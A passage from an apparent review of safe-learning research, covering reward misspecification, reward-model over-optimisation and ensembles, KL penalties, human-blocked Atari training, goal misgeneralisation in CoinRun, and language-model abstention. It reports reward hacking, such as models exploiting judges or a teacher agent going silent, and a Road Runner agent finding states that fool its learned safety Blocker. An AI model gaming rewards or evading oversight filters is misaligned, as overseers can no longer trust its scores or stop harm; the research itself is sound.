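| Less weight on later rewards | 0.91 | 0.79–1.11 |

The results were also not statistically significant with two-hour blocks or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. However, the rule passed two tests designed to detect false associations. One checked whether agreement with the rule predicted if patients died in an odd or an even time block, which agreement could not affect.

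Confounding is still a plausible explanation for the association. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could account for all of it if that factor changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a little over 45%. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors had controlled it, and either could have an effect that large. The rule also differs from what doctors did for more than half of patients, and off-policy evaluation has the least data on these cases.

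Earlier randomised trials give another reason for caution. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, two large trials of vasopressin, VASST and VANISH, found no overall reduction in deaths, although less severely ill patients in VASST seemed to benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors, puts the relative risk of death across trials of vasopressin and similar drugs at 0.95 (range 0.87 to 1.04) and describes the benefit in the 2025 study as higher than expected. The trials mostly tested whether to use the drug rather than when to start it, so better timing could still help.

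Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their rule prospectively, and they say it needs randomised trials before bedside use. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that they plan to introduce it in real clinical settings.

Other researchers are studying how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment that used the AI Clinician's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines whether critical-care physicians choose the plan that an AI system mentions, a similar plan or something else. Gottesman and colleagues suggested offering doctors several acceptable treatments instead of one. This leaves room for doctors' judgement and makes the policy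 easier to evaluate, because more of the recorded patients received a treatment it allows.

The randomised trial VASSPR, described in its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*, compares starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute with waiting until they reach 0.4. Whole hospitals switch between the two strategies, and doctors can depart from the assigned one when a patient needs something else. The trial can show whether starting earlier saves lives, but it tests two fixed thresholds rather than the learned rule, which also depends on how long the patient has been in shock, organ function and blood lactate.

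## Uncertain reward functions, from Lavaland to language models

The AI Clinician's developers were unsure what each treatment would do, but they knew the goal was to keep patients alive. In many tasks, the designers can't state what they want so simply. They write a reward that works in the situations they have in mind, and the agent then meets one they forgot. Even an agent that knows its surroundings perfectly can do harm by following such a reward exactly.

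### A reward written for grass and dirt

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. An engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects only target, grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for those and checks it on a training map that contains nothing else. The robot must then cross a map with lava, which the reward doesn't penalise. If the shortest route leads through the lava, a robot that takes the reward literally will drive into it.

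Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The engineer presumably chose the written reward because it led to good behaviour on the training map. That map had grass but no lava, so the written reward contains information about the intended reward for grass but not for lava.

In their model, the reward for a route is wᵀφ, where φ lists the route's features, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and w lists the value of each feature. If the intended values are w\*, the engineer writes the values w̃ with a probability proportional to

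exp(β · w\*ᵀφ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average list of features when the robot follows w̃ on the training map, and β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the robot's belief about the intended values after seeing the written ones:

P(w\* | w̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β · w\*ᵀφ̃)/Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is the belief beforehand, and Z(w\*) adds up the exponential over every reward that the engineer could have written.

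Suppose the training map has a dirt route of 8 moves and a shortcut of 5 moves, 4 of them over grass. Each move is worth −1 to the engineer, and she can write only two rewards, one that leads the robot along each route. If she minds grass, and each grass square is worth another −2 to her, the dirt route is worth −8 and the shortcut −13. With β = 1, she would write the dirt-route reward 99.3% of the time. If she doesn't mind grass, the shortcut is worth −5, and she would write the dirt-route reward only 4.7% of the time. A robot that considered both cases equally likely beforehand can be 95% sure that she minds grass after it receives the dirt-route reward.

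The robot might also think she is equally likely to value a square of lava at −100, 0 or +100. Neither training route crosses lava, so all three values make the written reward equally likely, and the robot's belief about lava doesn't change.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

This uncertainty has no effect on a robot that maximises expected reward. The three values for lava average to zero, so the robot would plan as if lava were harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible rewards from the posterior and pick the route that does best under the worst of them. Suppose the new map has a route of 5 moves that crosses two squares of lava, and a dirt route of 8 moves:

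| Value of a lava square | Route through lava | Dirt route |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −205 | −8 |
| 0 | −5 | −8 |
| +100 | +195 | −8 |
| Average | −5 | −8 |
| Worst case | −205 | −8 |

The cautious robot takes the dirt route because that route's worst case is better, even though the route through the lava has the higher average reward.

Worst-case planning also needs a baseline. If the designers encoded lava as a list of zeros, every plausible reward function would value it at exactly 0, and the robot would prefer lava to any ground that even one of those functions valued below 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured each reward relative to a common baseline. Of the baselines they tried, the average features from the training map worked best.

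They tested the method on maps with 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that had always agreed during training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot avoided the lava in the first version and was less often misled by the sensors in the second.

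In two harder versions, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square and had no indicator for lava. The method worked about as well as before when the engineer fitted her reward directly to those numbers. It did worse when she first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and target. The classifier could mistake a lava square for the target, which also made the literal robot perform worse.

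This caution makes the robot avoid anything new, even if it is good. In the example, the robot scores −8 instead of +195 if the unfamiliar squares turn out to be valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this missing "a giant pot of gold" and suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the intended one. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would match what the engineer wants. The method must also solve planning problems during inference, which is manageable on a small grid but slow in complex surroundings.

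### When a higher score means a worse answer

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to any question. Developers of language models therefore often train a reward model, usually another language model that outputs a score, on pairs of answers that people have compared. A common assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Some developers train a separate model for harm, as in Safe RLHF.

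The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. As it changes, its answers become less like those that people compared, so the scores become less reliable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

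They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new model's answers of

ln(probability under the new model / probability under the old model)

If the old model gives an answer once in 1,000 times and the new model always gives it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the old model never gives that answer, the divergence is infinite.

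The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and pick the one with the highest score. This has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score reaches its peak of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gold score of only 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β ln d).

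Simple random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. If an answer scores 2 points above average, its expected true quality is 1 point above average. The score overstates the improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or depend on the answer.

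Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. It also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers can slow over-optimisation by repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback, but each round brings a smaller gain.

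### Several reward models instead of one

One remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and be pessimistic when they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies all three to two invented answers.

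| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Answer A wins on the mean because its two high scores outweigh the low one, but it loses on the minimum and on the variance-penalised score. The variance-penalised result depends on the size of the penalty. With a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.5, A would score 6.2 and win. The minimum has no factor to tune, but one model that scores too harshly can cause a good answer to be rejected.

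Coste and colleagues copied Gao's set-up with smaller open models and, in some tests, reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. When the ensembles were used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic method over-optimised, and with noisy labels the final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with single reward models. Averaging the five models' scores still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

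With reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimisation, but stopping it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

### Mistakes that every reward model makes

In those tests, the labels came from a reward model instead of people, and the errors in them were random. Real people can share a bias, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

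One study pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar answers. But after a language model was trained against one of them, the reward models disagreed more about its answers, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs gave better protection against errors in the reward. On a summarisation task, the summary that such an ensemble picked from many candidates beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

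Even the more varied ensembles shared some mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training a model to write better summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers and so fewer details that could be wrong. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble gave the change a higher score, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when they are far from the training data.

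Adding more reward models helps little if their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the error variance of an average over J models:

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Here σ² is the error variance of one model and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.6 for five models and 0.505 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.5, the value for two models with independent errors.

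Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the scores alone. If three models all give an answer a 9, its true quality may be 9, or it may be 5 with every model 4 points too high. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases. To detect the error, developers need outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers exactly. Another language model is less useful as a check, because its errors can't be distinguished from errors that the ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining two checks of different kinds whose errors are independent.

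Ensembles were still the main way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty in 2026, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). They take a lot of computation, so some developers let the members share most of their network, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes. Sharing probably makes the members more likely to make the same errors, given how much separate pretraining helped in Eisenstein's tests.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead trains one reward model to output a range of scores and adjusts the range with conformal prediction, the technique behind SAFE-BOCP. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing the single score with a probability distribution that developers can use to calculate a cautious reward. But a range calibrated on old answers may be too narrow for the new kinds of answers that training produces.

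### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers can also penalise the language model for moving away from a model they trust, usually the one it started from. The reward for an answer becomes

score − β · ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

On average, this subtracts β times the KL divergence. With β = 0.1, an answer loses 0.69 points if the starting model gives it once in 1,000 times and the new model always gives it. The model can still learn unusual answers if their scores are high enough.

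The penalty keeps the model closer to the answers on which the reward model is reliable, but it doesn't correct the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Newer experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B as the judge. At every weight, the model learned to exploit the judge about as much as it did without a penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty clearly improved results with an ordinary reward model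 but made them worse with one fine-tuned to give cautious scores. This suggests that pessimism can replace the penalty in some cases.

Some developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for models that reason at length, leaves it out because such models have to change a lot from their starting point. Instead of using a learned reward model, DAPO gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among recent work that omits the penalty.

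This doesn't suit every task. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a weight of just 0.0001 prevented it. The same experiments show that a model can exploit simple rules too. The model sometimes left its reasoning section empty, so the researchers added a reward for length. Some of its answers then contained more empty sections.

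### When the trusted model is itself a guess

The penalty has a deeper problem if the starting model only imitates the people whom the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to the imitation while behaving very differently from those people.

Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance because it hasn't seen enough data to rule it out. The imitator is still good, and the KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01. An agent that always takes the harmful action has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6, from the imitator. The agent's divergence from the people is infinite, but the penalty measures only its divergence from the imitator.

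Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe how people behave. Shorter programs start with more weight, which halves for every extra bit of length. The argument has three steps:

1. Take any program that predicts people well, and add an instruction to switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward once some new event happens.
2. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can favour the original. The new program has less weight only because it is longer.
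3. The agent can wait for the event and then follow the reward-seeking policy. The imitator already gives that policy some probability, so the KL divergence is limited.

If the instruction takes 20 bits, the new program has about a millionth of the original's weight. The agent then incurs a one-off penalty of about 14 (20 × ln 2), however long it acts. This matters most if the reward is flawed in a way that makes the highest-reward policies harmful. More data makes simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the resulting protection grows extremely slowly.

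No real language model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent started from Mixtral, an open language model that also played the student. It earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive, and it had a limit on its total KL divergence over the conversation.

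With a KL limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher's first few silences used much of the KL allowance, but later ones added almost nothing to the divergence. With a limit of 10, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's conversations 85% of the time when the limit was 10 and 89% when it was 20.

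The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can use a limited KL allowance to switch to simple behaviour that a human teacher would rarely show. But the theorem also predicts that near-optimal policies are easy for the imitator to describe because they maximise a simple reward. Silence is simple for other reasons, so the test doesn't confirm that prediction. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

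### An imitator that leaves out doubtful actions

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns. The table shows an invented example with three models of a teacher.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
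| Explain | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ask the student a question | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.8, so the imitator asks a person for help with probability 0.2. Saying nothing has zero probability, so an agent that ever said nothing would have an infinite KL divergence, which would exceed any finite limit.

If one of the plausible models is correct, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people it imitates do. An agent therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the people, so a limit on the first divergence also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

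The agent has to ask for help whenever the plausible models disagree too much, and it may miss good actions that people would never think of. More seriously, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. An ensemble might approximate the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. Such coverage is hard to achieve. Eisenstein's reward models made the same mistakes even when they were pretrained separately.

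## Atari and CoinRun: human help in unfamiliar situations

Researchers have used video games to test simpler ways of getting human help than the one the pessimistic imitator uses. In one experiment, a person watched every move an agent made. In another, the agent had to decide when to ask for help.

### A person who blocks dangerous moves

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted agents to learn Atari games without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the human overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. Their method has three stages:

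1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches a slowed-down game and can replace any catastrophic action with a safe one before it takes effect. The agent then receives a penalty instead of its reward.
2. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these decisions which actions to block.
3. The Blocker takes over from the person, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

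The Blocker is a safety filter like those in the cooling plants, but it learns its rule from examples. Saunders and colleagues set it to block an action even when the estimated danger is fairly low, because missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless move.

| Game | What counts as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With the person and the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | more than 10,000 | 0 |
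| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | more than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | more than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

Saunders and colleagues chose these catastrophes because the agent could avoid all of them at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. The overseer therefore needed no skill at the game. A mistake that causes harm only hundreds of frames later would be much harder to recognise and block.

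Agents trained with the penalties but without the blocking caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped completely. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. An agent that has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen stops receiving penalties there, so later updates can erase what it learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Agents with a Blocker forget too, and in Pong they still attempted a catastrophe in about 1% of episodes, so the Blocker has to stay in place after training.

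### The game in which the Blocker failed

In Road Runner, the agent controls a bird that has to outrun a coyote. Learning agents tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote instead. This scene looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight.

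Saunders and colleagues compare the agent's exploration to a random search for situations that fool the Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate from one in every 500 frames to one in every 10,000.

The Pong Blocker was much more reliable, stopping every catastrophe even when Saunders and colleagues connected it to an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But the forbidden zone in Pong always looks much the same, while the bird in Road Runner can die in many different places.

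### Why a safer agent costs more to watch

The human time needed to train a Blocker is

time = (seconds per frame) × (frames per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, saw an attempted catastrophe about once every 166 frames, and needed to label 120 of these attempts. That comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

This was easy because the agent attempted catastrophes often at first. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one per 100,000 frames. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that careful from the start would take 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. For another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, the estimate is at least a year, because an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from.

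Saunders and colleagues conclude that their method would not scale to more complex environments. Their suggestions include having the agent seek out catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them, and calling the person only when the agent approaches a danger or an unfamiliar place. However, an algorithm that decides when to call would have to detect every new kind of catastrophe.

### Running past the coin

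In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, has to avoid monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the monsters and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

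The reward in CoinRun was correct, unlike the one in Lavaland. But during training, an agent that ran to the right-hand end earned as much reward as one that looked for the coin, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong aim. Falling into the first pit would have been a failure of capability instead. They argue that the wrong aim may be more dangerous, because an incompetent agent only causes accidents, while a capable one can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The wrong aim is also hard to notice beforehand, since the agent does well on any test that resembles its training.

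An unfamiliar situation doesn't always have one obviously right answer. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Its training hadn't shown whether colour or shape mattered, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find them elsewhere. But designers can only vary a feature if they realise it might change.

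*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on levels where the coins had been moved, without receiving any rewards there. It then went back for coins that a standard agent missed. This method requires access to the new situations while the agent can still learn from them.

### An agent that asks too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could solve the problem. They trained one agent with the coin at the end and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

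The first agent's network gives each possible action a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Trinh and colleagues compared five signals of uncertainty:

- the probability of the most likely action
- the logit of the highest-scoring action
- the probability of the action the agent picked
- the logit of the action the agent picked
- the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the actions

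The agent asked for help when the entropy was above a threshold, or when one of the other signals was below its threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.5 on the highest probability, it would act alone if its probabilities were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and ask if they were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The experimenters based the thresholds on values seen in training, so they could control roughly how often the agent asked.

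Over 1,000 test levels, agents using any of the five signals reached the coin more often than an agent without help, even when they asked for help very rarely. The five signals worked about equally well. However, these agents asked most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been during training. They had usually passed the coin by then, and they had rarely asked when it came into view.

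Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, a separate network that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point. The farther an input lands from that point, the more unfamiliar it is taken to be. The detector did only slightly better than the five signals on the raw images, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. It did better on the features that the agent's own network extracts from the image.

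An agent that asked the mentor for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat agents that used the five uncertainty signals and did about as well as those that used the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect the random requests worked because they came throughout the level, so the mentor could often guide the agent before it missed the coin.

### Features that leave out the coin

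To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues used the test levels to train two rules for when to ask for help, which wouldn't be possible in most real applications. Both rules did far better than every other method, and even better than the mentor playing alone.

Under the first rule, which used the raw image, the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Under the second, which used the agent's internal features, it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. Many coins lay on ledges, so this was a good rule for an agent that couldn't tell where the coin was.

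Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn every reward without noticing it. If that is right, no rule based only on those features can recognise a misplaced coin, whatever the threshold. The theory in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an agent can judge how similar a new state is to earlier ones, which this agent could not do.

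### A benchmark for handing over control

The result also held outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. At every step, the agent decided whether to act or let an expert act, and each step by the expert reduced the reward. The agent had never worked with the expert, and the test tasks differed from the training tasks.

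This makes it hard to choose a threshold beforehand. Danesh and colleagues set up a rehearsal in which a deliberately undertrained agent plays the learner and the fully trained agent plays the expert. Methods that used the rehearsal performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

No single method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. A rule trained with access to the expert and the test tasks did much better in 10 environments. Danesh and colleagues infer that most methods are too simple, since they compare a single number with a threshold. The experts were computer programs, so the benchmark doesn't measure the mistakes a human expert may make or the time they may need to understand the situation.

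### What networks do far from their data

Asking for help when confidence is low only works if a network becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Many researchers have reported networks that instead give wrong answers to such inputs with high confidence. But Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar.

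This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without using the input. For a network trained to sort images into ten equally common classes, the constant is a probability of 10% for each class. For a network trained to predict a number and a margin of error, it is the average number with a wide margin. Kang and colleagues saw this drift on eight datasets of images and text, with different types of network and training objective.

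Their explanation is that a trained network responds strongly to the patterns in its training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's constants, which training has set to produce something close to the best single answer for all inputs.

The outputs don't always drift towards the constant. Images deliberately altered to fool a network produced stronger signals than ordinary images, and the outputs moved away from the constant. The same happened when Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces and had a network estimate the people's ages. The network gave older estimates for noisier photographs, perhaps because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. With blurred photographs, the outputs drifted towards the constant as usual.

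Low confidence is therefore a useful warning, but high confidence doesn't show that an input is familiar. A detector that looks at the input directly can catch some of what the agent's features leave out, but it may miss small changes that matter or react to large, irrelevant ones. In tests by Danesh and colleagues, an anomaly detector of this kind was not better overall than simple confidence scores, which beat it in 10 of the 19 environments.

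The constant answer also has to be a cautious one. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a task of sorting images into ten classes, where a correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. If the network ignores the image, each class has an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so abstaining is better. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because it still picks a class even when its predicted probabilities drift towards 10% for each. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

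A CoinRun agent has mostly run to the right, so the constant might be to keep running right. Kang and colleagues leave tasks with several steps to future work.

### When to act and when to abstain

An agent with a reliable estimate of its confidence still needs a rule for when to act. Suppose a correct action earns 1, an error costs c and abstaining earns 0. If the action is correct with probability p, its expected score is

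p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make the agent act only when its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold t, the designers can set c/(1 + c) = t and solve for c, which gives

c = t/(1 − t)

At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An agent with 70% confidence would expect 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At 80% it would expect 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so it should act.

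| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 70% confidence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | act |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | act |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | abstain |

If mistakes do lasting damage, c is large. When a mistake does 999 times as much harm as a success does good, the agent must be more than 99.9% confident to act, so a small error in its confidence can change its decision.

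Asking for help may also carry a penalty, which lowers the threshold for acting. If the penalty is q and the help brings no reward, the agent should act when p is greater than (c − q)/(1 + c). With c = 3 and q = 0.4, the threshold is 2.6/4 = 0.65, so the agent with 70% confidence should now act.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, proposes stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for language-model tests. (The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Most tests award 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else (the first row of the table), so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

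*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same scores multiplied by 1 − t. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, an error loses 0.85 and abstaining earns 0. This scaling doesn't change the best choice. The paper notes that the rule gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model knows how likely it is to be right.

### Do language models abstain when they should?

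*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable, but their answers to the user leave this out. This failure differs from the one in CoinRun, where the agent's features seemed to lack the necessary information.

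Telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't reliably help it decide when to abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models rarely abstained even when the penalty was very high, so their average scores became strongly negative. Telling them to base the decision on their own uncertainty made almost no difference.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models that do abstain are following the threshold. He asked 12 versions of four small open models 1,000 short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When he added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

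Without the extra line, many decisions were inconsistent. On up to 40% of the questions, one model's decisions didn't fit any fixed level of confidence. For example, it would abstain at a lower threshold and answer at a higher one. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

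These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones respond more. Moon cites a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than a model that always abstains.

Training may improve this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that teaches models to adapt their decisions to a threshold in the prompt, which an earlier method had failed to do. But when Moon trained a model on two thresholds, it didn't follow others consistently. Trained on four, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test he had specified beforehand.

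### Confidence on new kinds of question

Software outside the model can also apply the threshold, which guarantees that raising it never leads to more answers. Moon asked each model in a separate conversation whether its answer was correct, and used the probability it gave to "correct" as its confidence. He then recalibrated this confidence using questions with known answers.

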